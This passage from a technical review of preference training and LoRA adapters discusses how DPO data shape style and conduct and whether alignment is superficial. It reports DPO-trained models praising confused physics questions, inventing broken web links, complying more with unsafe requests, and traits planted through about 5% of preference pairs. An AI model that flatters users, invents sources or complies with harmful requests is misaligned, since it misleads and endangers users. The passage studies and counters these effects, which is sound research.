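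An $R^2$ of 0.9 is strong for a prediction made before DPO, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the same SAE produced the predictions and measured the outcome. The score also pools style and content clusters, so it can't show which kind changed more.

### What training on Dolci changed

The analysis by answer features found many features of style, including formatting, stock refusal phrases and the tone of a typical assistant. It also found pairs in which the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request. Compliance counts as conduct under the rewriting test, and DPO changed it. On a set of safety tests, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7% after SFT to 21.7% after DPO.

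The model also complied with more harmless requests, up from 88.8% to 98.8%, so DPO had made it more willing to comply in general. Three larger or differently trained models changed in the same two ways. All four improved on 17 reasoning and knowledge tests, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Answers on these tests are scored for correctness, so layout alone can't explain the improvement, although longer written reasoning might contribute.

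Bhalla and colleagues used the analysis by prompt to identify four narrower behaviours, then tested each in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 new prompts. All four became more common after DPO, but some concern style and others content.

Preference labels can reward sycophancy on physics questions. In Dolci, some chosen answers to confused questions about quantum mechanics begin by telling the user how deep or valid the question is, while the rejected answers go straight to the physics. The researchers wrote physics prompts containing nonsense equations and had GPT-5.5 rate, from 1 to 7, how much each reply praised the question. The average rating rose from 1.32 to 2.18.

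That rating measures only tone. The paper also describes a reply in which the DPO model accepted a speculative premise it should have corrected, which would be a change in content. But on a broader set of sycophancy tests, the model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed the score only slightly. The evidence that DPO increased flattery on physics questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased agreement with false physics.

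Rewarding a presentation habit, such as linking to sources, can lead a model to make factual errors. When users ask for resources on sensitive topics, such as stereotypes in healthcare, some chosen answers in Dolci include web links and the rejected answers don't. Across the 100 test prompts, the model gave 37 links that didn't work after SFT and 412 after DPO. Each invented link is a false claim about where the user can find something.

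The model also got better at naming a benchmark from a description with the name removed, improving from 8% to 25% correct. In the Dolci examples printed in the paper, the chosen and rejected answers name the same dataset, but the chosen answer adds a justification. A preference for justifications can't easily explain why the model named the right benchmark more often.

The remaining behaviour is writing crude fan fiction. In some Dolci pairs, the chosen answer is the story the user asked for and the rejected answer is a refusal. Ratings of how strongly the model's stories showed the genre's typical elements rose from 3.26 to 3.87.

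### Removing a signal from the training

A correlation between the pairs and the later changes doesn't prove that particular pairs caused the changes. Researchers can test this by removing a signal from the training and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of removing a signal, and the 100-pair example shows how they differ.

Data filtering removes the examples in which the unwanted feature explains the choice. Suppose a team drops ten of the 15 pairs that a formatted wrong answer won. Formatted and plain answers then win five conflicting pairs each, and a new fit gives formatting and correctness the same weight, 1.47. Token filtering instead keeps the pair but leaves out the tokens that carry the style, such as the symbols that make text bold.

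Reward shaping keeps all the data and changes the loss. It requires a detector that gives each answer a score $c$ for the unwanted feature:

$$\text{loss on one pair} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \lambda\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]\big)$$

The added term accounts for part of the choice, so the model doesn't need to learn that part. If the detector in the example gives a difference of +1 or −1 for formatting, setting $\lambda$ to 2.02 reduces the model's formatting weight to zero and leaves its correctness weight at 0.92. A larger value overcorrects. With $\lambda$ at 5, the model would learn a formatting weight of −2.98 and avoid formatting even where it helps. A negative $\lambda$ strengthens the feature.

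Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt that accounts for a feature of the answer. When an answer contains bold text, for example, the team adds an instruction to use bold heavily. Only the model in training receives this instruction, not the reference model. The instruction makes bold text more likely, so the model is under less pressure to learn it as a general habit. The team leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

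Activation steering applies the same idea inside the model. During training, the team adds a steering vector for the unwanted feature. The vector makes the feature more likely without changing the weights.

Bhalla and colleagues first tried these methods on traits they had planted. For about 5% of the Dolci prompts, they replaced the original pair of answers with one in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. The traits included a cheerful tone, bureaucratic formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions and working the word "goblin" into explanations. The trained models acquired the traits, and the methods substantially reduced them. Token filtering worked less well on broad traits such as formality, which are not confined to a particular set of words.

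But the pairs alone were not enough to give the model a trait. The researchers also had to rewrite about 5% of the SFT answers, because DPO can't easily promote a behavior the starting model almost never shows. The alternative, training harder with a smaller $\beta$ and a higher learning rate, damaged the model's other abilities. The effect of a preference dataset therefore depends on what the model already does.

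#### Formatting

In the main style experiment, the researchers tried to keep Llama-3.1-8B from learning five kinds of formatting from Dolci, targeting one per run: bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. They then searched the model's answers to the reasoning and knowledge tests for all five, which avoids relying on a judge with its own stylistic preferences. They report the results as recovery, where 0% means the model uses a format as often as after ordinary DPO and 100% means as often as after SFT. For example, if tables appeared in 20% of answers after SFT, 80% after DPO and 35% after an intervention, recovery would be (80 − 35)/(80 − 20) = 75%.

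Token filtering and reward shaping worked best. They often brought formatting close to its SFT level with little loss of accuracy on the tests, which suggests that most of the model's gains from DPO didn't depend on the extra formatting. But the results varied greatly with the detector.

The interventions also affected other formatting. Targeting bold text, for instance, could make emoji and tables rarer. Filters based on linear probes behaved much like general formatting detectors, even though the researchers had trained each probe to distinguish its target from one of the other four formats as well as from plain text.

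Detectors based on single SAE features were more selective but less effective. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that an SAE splits a format into several narrower features, such as bold in Markdown and bold in LaTeX. A detector that uses only one of these features leaves other formats alone but misses some instances of the format it targets.

These side effects limit what a team can conclude from removing a style signal. If a team suppresses bold text and the model's explanations get worse, the loss of bold may be the cause, but the intervention may also have removed tables or step-by-step layout. The team would need to measure those too before attributing the change to bold.

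#### Refusals

Filtering had a clearer result for unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues ranked the pairs by how strongly the label favoured a compliant answer over a refusal, dropped the top 5% and repeated DPO. They also tried reward shaping, with the sign set to strengthen refusals. Each cell of the table gives the average rate of harmful responses, then the rate of compliance with harmless requests.

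| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

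Three of the models were trained on Dolci, and Tulu 3 was trained on a different preference mixture. The two intervention columns show results for the best setting found, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

Removing one pair in twenty reversed the rise in harmful responses in all four models. Three of them kept most of their gain on harmless requests, while Olmo 3 7B kept a little under half. The fall in harmful responses is good evidence that the removed pairs caused the rise, since the model, the loss and the rest of the data stayed the same. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than they had after SFT.

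Activation steering was less reliable. Strengthening the refusal direction while the model trained on chosen answers made the model less responsive to that direction afterwards. The researchers suspect that the model learns to compensate for the added vector when the labels favour the opposite behaviour. Applying the vector to the rejected answers worked better, at least in Tulu 3, where harmful responses fell to 8.8% instead of 17.9%.

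#### Narrow behaviours

Filtering was much less successful with the narrower behaviours. Removing the prompts about identifying datasets didn't reduce the model's ability to name benchmarks, which was 28% compared with 25% after ordinary DPO. Removing the fan fiction prompts left the fan fiction score almost unchanged, at 3.91 compared with 3.87. Bhalla and colleagues also dropped 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained web addresses, and broken links fell from 412 to 354, still far above the 37 after SFT. Strong reward shaping reduced praise on physics questions from 2.18 to 1.80, but the researchers found a statistically reliable reduction only for the links.

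The analysis had predicted that these behaviours would increase, but the pairs it identified can't be the main cause of the increase in benchmark naming or fan fiction. Other pairs may promote related behaviour. For fan fiction, the researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, and they suggest that DPO amplified a tendency the model already had.

#### Tone

Reward shaping can also strengthen a tone, but style and ability aren't fully separate. Bhalla and colleagues used it to make Llama-3.1-8B more playful across the whole dataset. Average accuracy on the 17 tests fell by 0.3 percentage points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost zero.

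When training promoted a poetic tone on only about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, average accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary DPO. The model's writing became more poetic when the prompt asked for creative work and changed little on other prompts. Preference training can therefore teach a model when to use a style, if the data tie the style to a particular kind of prompt.

### What the pairs leave undecided

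The preference pairs alone can explain why a tuned model formats too much. In the 100-pair example, the fit is free to give correctness any weight, but it still favours formatting. Llama-3.1-8B also began to format more after training on Dolci, in runs that probably trained all its weights. Excessive formatting in a model tuned with an adapter therefore does not by itself show that the adapter was too small. Preference data can also change more than surface features, since about 5% of the pairs were enough to change how often four models gave harmful responses.

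But many datasets don't determine how a model should divide weight between style and content. Suppose the 20 conflicting pairs were missing from the example, so that one answer was better on both counts in every pair. The 95% win rate would still require the two weights to add up to 2.94, but any split between them would fit equally well. A model that relied only on correctness would have the same training loss as one that relied only on formatting, but the first would choose a formatted wrong answer over a plain right one 5% of the time, and the second would do so 95% of the time.

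In that case, the outcome depends on the model and on which of its parameters training can change. If formatting and correctness are equally easy to read from the hidden states, gradient descent starting from zero gives each a weight of 1.47, and the model is undecided between a formatted wrong answer and an unformatted correct one. If formatting shifts the hidden states four times as far as correctness does, its weight is 2.77 and correctness gets 0.17, so the formatted wrong answer wins 93% of the time. An adapter could favor either feature, because the few directions it trains may make one easier to use than the other. The choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning is therefore most likely to matter when style and content always agree in the training pairs, and a team would see the difference only by testing both models on pairs where they conflict.

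## How much a small adapter can learn

One way to check whether a small adapter has room only for style is to compare how much information a preference dataset contains with how much the adapter can store.

### Bits in the labels and bits in the text

A label that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit, so the labels on 60,000 pairs carry at most 60,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab calculated that a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. The lab also cites Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after long training. At that rate, the adapter could store about 6 million bits, 100 times the maximum for those labels. Even the 259,922 labels in Dolci would use less than 5% of that capacity.

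Each label may contain much less than one bit about correctness. In the 100-pair example from the previous section, learning correctness after formatting lowers the average loss by 0.031 nats, or about 0.045 bits per pair, which is about 2,700 bits over 60,000 such pairs. An adapter that learned the formatting but not the physics would have had ample capacity for both. The training signal for physics was weak, and it would be just as weak in full fine-tuning.

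Pairs meant to teach facts can have the same problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses synthetic preference pairs to update a model's knowledge, and reports that most of the rejected answers are factually correct and differ from the chosen ones only in style. It proposes using a judge model to identify these style-only pairs, then training on them with reversed labels and a reduced weight. Suppose two of every five pairs differ in both facts and style, and the other three differ only in style. Each reversed pair then gets a weight of 2/3, so the pushes towards the preferred style cancel (2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0) and the push towards the correct facts remains. This method changes the loss but not the number of trained parameters.

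Counting labels has a serious limit, however, because DPO also trains on the tokens of both answers. In the notation used earlier, one pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the trained parameters. Once the two texts are fixed, the label decides only which of them training makes more likely. That is the one bit. But the bracket depends on the texts themselves, and they can contain far more. If a stronger model wrote the chosen answer, the update pushes towards facts and arguments that the model in training might never have produced.

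If each answer has 200 tokens, the 60,000 pairs contain 24 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss at around 1 bit per token, so memorising all that text would take about 24 million bits. That is four times the capacity of the rank-1 adapter and half that of a rank-8 adapter. DPO can lower its loss without memorising either answer, so this is a very loose upper limit on what the adapter must learn. Still, we can't conclude from the 60,000 label bits that a rank-1 adapter has enough room.

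The estimate is more useful when the model being trained wrote both answers, because the labels are then the only new information apart from the prompts. If other models wrote the answers, the answers also contain new information, so the number of labels does not limit how much the adapter can learn.

### When an adapter keeps up with full fine-tuning

Experiments can show whether adapters have too little capacity in practice. For *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models both with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and by updating all the weights (full fine-tuning), and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The best rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.

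The supervised experiments made a single pass over Tulu 3, a dataset of instructions and answers, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. With high-rank adapters, the loss fell along almost the same curve as with full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first, then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. The researchers think this happens when the adapter runs out of capacity. The loss then keeps falling, but more slowly.

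On a subset of 10,000 reasoning examples, adapters also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix. A team whose adapter underperforms at a large batch size could easily mistake this problem for a lack of capacity.

In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The models were rewarded for solving maths problems correctly. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the run supplies about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter has about ten times that many parameters. In a larger experiment on harder problems, models with adapters and fully tuned models improved almost identically, and both began to backtrack and check their work.

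In other reinforcement learning results, adapters nearly match full fine-tuning. *SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason using reflections on their own attempts, reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems.

#### Which layers have adapters

An adapter's placement can matter more than its size. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even when the attention adapters had slightly more trained parameters (0.25 billion at rank 256, against 0.24 billion at rank 128 for the feed-forward adapters). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results further.

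Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. If one of those papers reports that an adapter learned little beyond style, the adapter's placement could be the reason.

In the lab's explanation, how much training on one example affects another depends on how similar their gradients are, and the layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to that similarity. An adapter that covers those layers should therefore generalise from one example to the next much as full fine-tuning does, at least early in training. If so, DPO's tendency to learn the most distinguishable differences first would carry over to adapters without becoming stronger.

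Rank affects how closely the adapter follows full fine-tuning. Take one weight matrix at the first step of gradient descent. Let $h_j$ be the hidden states in the training data, and let $u_j$ be the change in the matrix's output for $h_j$ that would lower the loss. Training then changes the output for another hidden state $h$ in proportion to

$$\sum_j u_j\,(h_j \cdot h) \;\;\text{(full fine-tuning)}, \qquad \sum_j u_j\,(A h_j \cdot A h) \;\;\text{(adapter)}$$

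The matrix $A$ is still random at this point, so the adapter uses a noisy estimate of the similarity between $h_j$ and $h$. Two unrelated hidden states of length 1 have a true similarity of 0. If $A$ is scaled so that the estimate is right on average, the estimate is typically off by about 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.09 at rank 128.

This noise hides weak regularities before strong ones, so it favours style only where style is the stronger regularity. At some ranks, it might hide whatever correct answers on different subjects have in common while numbering remains detectable. The effect should be modest in practice, because the noise averages out over the hundreds of adapted matrices in a large model and because $A$ itself soon begins to train.

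#### What a matching loss can miss

None of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments used DPO. The supervised ones compared models by average loss per token, which can miss differences that matter for the dispute over style. Suppose a 200-token answer contains a one-token date, and one model gives the correct date a probability of 50% while another gives it 10%. If they agree on everything else, their average losses differ by only 0.008, about 1% of a typical loss of 0.69. Their loss curves would look the same on a chart, even though the second model usually gets the date wrong.

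*LLiMba* (2026) used SFT to teach a 3-billion-parameter model Sardinian with several types of adapter. All produced comparably fluent text and scored similarly on automatic measures of overlap with reference texts. But a rank-64 LoRA adapter confidently invented details about the footballer Gigi Riva and about *cantu a tenore*, a Sardinian style of singing, even though the training data contained the correct facts. A rank-256 adapter using rsLoRA, a variant that scales the correction differently, got these details right.

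The rank-64 result fits the surface hypothesis's prediction, since the adapter learned the language but not the facts. But rank can't be the whole explanation, because a rank-256 adapter of another variant, DoRA, produced more fabrications than any other adapter, despite having the same data and hyperparameters as the accurate rsLoRA adapter. The evidence also comes from a few qualitative checks, and from SFT rather than DPO. At most, it shows that adapters with equal fluency or similar loss can differ in knowledge.

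### Reasoning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the adapter much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each with its own input direction, output direction and strength. TinyLoRA keeps the strongest terms of the frozen matrix $W$ and learns how to recombine them:

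$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $V$ and $U$ contain the input and output directions, $\Sigma$ contains the strengths, and the matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$. Many layers can share the same $v_i$, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. SFT on the same problems reached only 83% and 84% at these sizes. Across their experiments, SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as reinforcement learning.

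The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure from earlier work. The average over six maths benchmarks, most of them harder, is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. The scores for the untrained and fully tuned models also come from the earlier work, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps between scores.

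Twenty-six bytes are too few to store much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. This fits the view that fine-tuning brings out what the model learned in pretraining. But the model gave more correct answers, which is more than a change of style. Part of the gain might come from learning to write the final answer in the expected form, since the reward required an exact match. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, a possibility that Morris and colleagues raise because Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama on GSM8K.

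The contrast with SFT has a plausible explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the reward marks those that reach the right answer. Incidental features, such as opening with "Let's see", appear in both right and wrong solutions, so their effects tend to cancel. SFT has no such signal, so the model has to imitate each example's wording along with its method, which soon exceeds a tiny adapter's capacity.

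DPO resembles both SFT and reinforcement learning. Like reinforcement learning, it compares answers, so features that are equally frequent in the chosen and rejected answers cancel. But like SFT, it usually trains on a fixed set of texts, often not written by the model itself, and features that accompany the label, such as the numbering in the ice pairs, don't cancel. A very small adapter might therefore learn a single consistent difference in style or conduct from preference pairs, but have trouble with a mixture of many. Morris and colleagues didn't test this, because they used only SFT and reinforcement learning.

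### Different changes to the weights

An adapter can match full fine-tuning on a test while changing the weights differently. Morris and colleagues cite three studies relevant to whether these differences make adapters more superficial.

Biderman and colleagues (2024) state their main finding in their title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Thinking Machines Lab cites them on the first half, that LoRA falls behind when training resembles pretraining, with datasets too large for the adapter to store. Morris and colleagues cite them on the benefit, that a low-rank update can preserve information already in the model. Both effects matter when a team compares tuned models. A test of the training material may make an adapter look superficial because it learned fewer new facts, and the same test doesn't measure how much older knowledge a fully tuned model has lost.

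Shuttleworth and colleagues argue, according to Morris and colleagues' summary, that LoRA makes only superficial changes to models. They reported "intruder dimensions", strong directions in a tuned weight matrix that resemble none of the directions in the original. For example, if a matrix consists of three terms with strengths 10, 8 and 5, and an adapter adds a term of strength 9 at right angles to all of them, the new term ranks second. Full fine-tuning can spread a change of the same overall size over thousands of directions, so that none stands out.

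The term "intruder dimension" describes the structure of the weights, not what the new direction does. The direction might add numbering to every answer, or it might make the model refuse dangerous requests. A change that looks like a foreign addition to the weights can therefore still alter the model's conduct.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning, when free to change every weight, changes relatively few of them, yet the update has nearly full rank. An update can have full rank even if it changes few weights. For example, changing only the numbers on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix affects 4,096 of its 16.8 million numbers, or 0.02%, but the change has rank 4,096 because each of those numbers acts in its own direction. By contrast, a rank-1 adapter can change all 16.8 million numbers at once, but only along one direction.

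A small adapter cannot exactly reproduce a high-rank update from full fine-tuning. But in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning, so quite different weight changes can produce equal performance on a task. The rank of a full fine-tuning update is therefore a poor guide to the rank an adapter needs.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning on preference pairs

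The evidence so far comes from SFT and reinforcement learning, and DPO needs its own comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning. The largest early study of adapters and preference data, *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), reports more than 300 experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, but none of them trained all the weights. They compared LoRA with QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to save memory, and the two gave similar results.

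One of its findings is that a poor result from an adapter can reflect the model it started from. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters with DPO on pairs from the BeaverTails dataset in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They then gave the models prompts likely to elicit toxic text and scored the output with a classifier, where higher is better. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 1.27 to 3.52, and its accuracy on a broad knowledge test barely changed, from 53.5% to 52.9%. With the same method and pairs, Mistral-7B without instruction tuning fell from 1.26 to −3.70.

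The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes small gains from DPO with adapters. A rank-32 adapter raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.4 to 58.7, but lowered its BIG-Bench score from 44.6 to 43.0. The gains for larger models were negligible, so the developers kept the SFT versions of those. The report has no fully tuned model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the adapter, the preference pairs or the loss limited the gains.

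#### A test with no style to learn

Feng and Yang (2026) make a direct comparison in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They taught GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Each preference pair had the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. The answers had no layout or tone, so the model could learn only content.

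| Training | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 87.70% | 88.48% |

The adapter finished 1.6 percentage points behind full fine-tuning. But it was already 2.2 points behind before DPO began, so the gap arose during SFT, and DPO narrowed it slightly.

Capacity doesn't explain the gap well either. After three passes of SFT, accuracy was 85.7% at rank 4, 86.3% at rank 8 and 85.2% at rank 16. If the adapter had been too small, rank 16 should have done best. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Feng and Yang gave the adapter four times the full fine-tuning rate during SFT and apparently the same rate during DPO, while experiments by Thinking Machines Lab suggest a factor of about ten. Feng and Yang also ran each setting only once, and the loss they print omits the reference model, which standard DPO includes.

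#### Scoring a surface habit and quality separately

A decisive experiment would run DPO twice on the same preference pairs, once training only an adapter and once training all the weights, then score the factual accuracy and style of the answers separately. No published study appears to have done exactly this, though a preliminary check in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) comes close.

Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the answers in an existing preference dataset, with first names that signal a gender and a race. Simulated annotators then chose between the answers based partly on quality and partly on the name, and on average they favoured names associated with women and names associated with Black people. A signature is clearly style under the rewriting test. To measure quality, the researchers removed the signatures and had a separate reward model score the remaining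 text.

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a rank-32 adapter on all linear layers. The middle columns show how much probability the model gave to the favoured names when it signed an answer.

| Training | Women's names | Black-coded names | Quality score without signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.498 | 0.517 | −3.30 |
| DPO, all weights | 0.964 | 0.992 | −2.75 |
| DPO, adapter, 10 times the full rate | 0.952 | 0.988 | −2.71 |
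| DPO, adapter, 40 times the full rate | 0.996 | 0.998 | −2.46 |

At ten times the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, the adapter learned the signature slightly less than full fine-tuning did and gained slightly more in quality, 0.59 points compared with 0.55. The quality difference is well within the noise, since the score after full fine-tuning had a 95% interval of about ±0.28 across three runs. If small adapters favoured surface features, the adapter would have learned the signature as thoroughly as full fine-tuning and gained less in quality. Changing the adapter's learning rate made more difference than switching from an adapter to full fine-tuning.

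This is the best evidence against the idea that adapters are especially prone to learning style from preference pairs, but it comes from a single run on a very small model. The reward model also doesn't check facts and may reward a confident tone or a longer answer. Ferrara and colleagues didn't try ranks below 32, where limited capacity would be more likely to show.

#### Real annotators and a larger model

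In one of the main experiments in the same paper, Ferrara and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a rank-32 adapter on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 human annotators' choices between answers. The annotators tended to prefer longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. Ferrara and colleagues did not fully fine-tune this model, but their measurements can still show whether the adapter learned more than a preference for length and formatting.

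After DPO, the model used Markdown in 56.7% of answers, up from 56.0%, a change well within the variation between runs. The quality score, measured after removing the markup, rose from 4.67 to 6.18. Length could explain part of the increase, because the average answer grew from 310 to 378 tokens and this reward model tends to score longer answers higher.

The researchers also trained the adapter with R-DPO, Park and colleagues' modified loss, which penalises length. Answers then averaged 317 tokens, and 56.8% used Markdown. The quality score still rose to 5.50. This 0.83-point gain was 55% of the original 1.51-point gain, with length and Markdown use close to their starting levels.

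The rest could be better content, a more pleasing tone or both, and the reward model's scores don't distinguish between them. Markdown use may also have changed little because Ferrara and colleagues had already trained the model to reproduce the answers that most annotators chose.

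## The claim that alignment changes only the surface

The surface hypothesis about adapters is a version of an older and broader claim about alignment, the tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this claim the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

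### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model by SFT on 1,000 prompts and answers. They used no preference data and followed a standard recipe, apparently updating all the weights. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform assistant-like tone. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%.

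This is good evidence that 1,000 examples can produce answers people like, but weaker evidence that the examples taught only style. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, each paired with a full or partial refusal that explained the reason. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. If those 13 examples caused this, a very small amount of data changed what the model does. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a version without them, so their effect is uncertain.

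The same recipe can also make a model less safe. When Chen and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful requests whose responses received the most harmful rating rose from 66% to 84%. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to answer whatever it was asked.

### Counting the tokens that change

If tuning teaches only a format, the base model (the model before any tuning) should already favour most of the words that the aligned model writes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested this on 1,000 prompts. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer each prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

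The tokens outside the top three were often openers and connectives such as "Thank", "Here" and "However". The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts, and they differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models tuned by SFT alone, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct.

The method understates the changes because the base model always continues the chat model's text, even after the two disagree. If disagreements were independent and equally likely at every position, a base model writing by itself would diverge from that text at about the fifth token. In practice it would diverge sooner, since disagreements are most common near the start. A base model can also easily finish a refusal that it would never have begun. Lin and colleagues treat often-changed tokens such as "cannot" and "sorry" largely as a matter of style, but the decision to refuse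 is conduct under the rewriting test.

A count also weights every token equally, though a single token can make an answer wrong. In the bakery problem described earlier, Chen and colleagues show that the base model, given the chat model's correct working, would have got the total wrong by writing 8 instead of 6 as its first digit.

Training that rewards correct answers can also leave most token probabilities largely unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and found that the largest changes in token probabilities were concentrated in a small subset of positions, while most positions stayed fairly stable. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models trained on reasoning and found that SFT shifted tokens much more broadly than reinforcement learning did, including many formatting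 words. A low count of changed tokens is therefore poor evidence that a change is stylistic. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of alignment affects a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

### Alignment by prompt alone

Lin and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could replace tuning. Their method, URIAL, leaves the weights unchanged and puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question. The prompt contains general instructions and three example answers, which restate the question, list points where appropriate and end with a summary. GPT models scored the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, factuality and safety.

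With this prompt, the base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, ahead of the official SFT version at 4.44. The base Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, ahead of its chat version at 4.67, although the chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF. The base Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, behind its chat version at 4.47.

The prompt changed more than how the answers were presented. Llama-2-7B's safety score was 1.57 with a bare template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight. One of the three examples pairs a question about torturing a friend who stole money with an answer that explains the ethical problem and suggests other ways to deal with the friend.

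URIAL helped much less with mathematics. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat model reached 23.0%. Lin and colleagues themselves say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics and coding.

### Why cheap changes can still be large

The claim that alignment changes only style doesn't follow from its two premises, which are that pretraining supplies the knowledge an aligned model uses and that a few examples or a prompt can bring out most of that model's behaviour. Both premises are plausible for ordinary chat, but a change that is easy to produce can still matter a great deal. For example, the instruction "refuse every request" is three words long and adds no knowledge, but a model that followed it would be useless.

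Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a case in which base models already had the relevant information, but post-training changed more than the surface. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, so the information was available before post-training. Several base models didn't use it in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers. Post-training therefore changed what the models asserted without needing to supply the information.

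Post-training can also move a model's judgements away from those of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with human participants in psychology experiments. Post-training worsened the match in every domain, most in reasoning and psycholinguistics, and more in newer generations of models. The paper suggests that training for correct reasoning may overwrite human biases that base models reproduce. If so, post-training changes the conclusions models reach, not only their wording. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from preference training.

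### Retraining only the output layer

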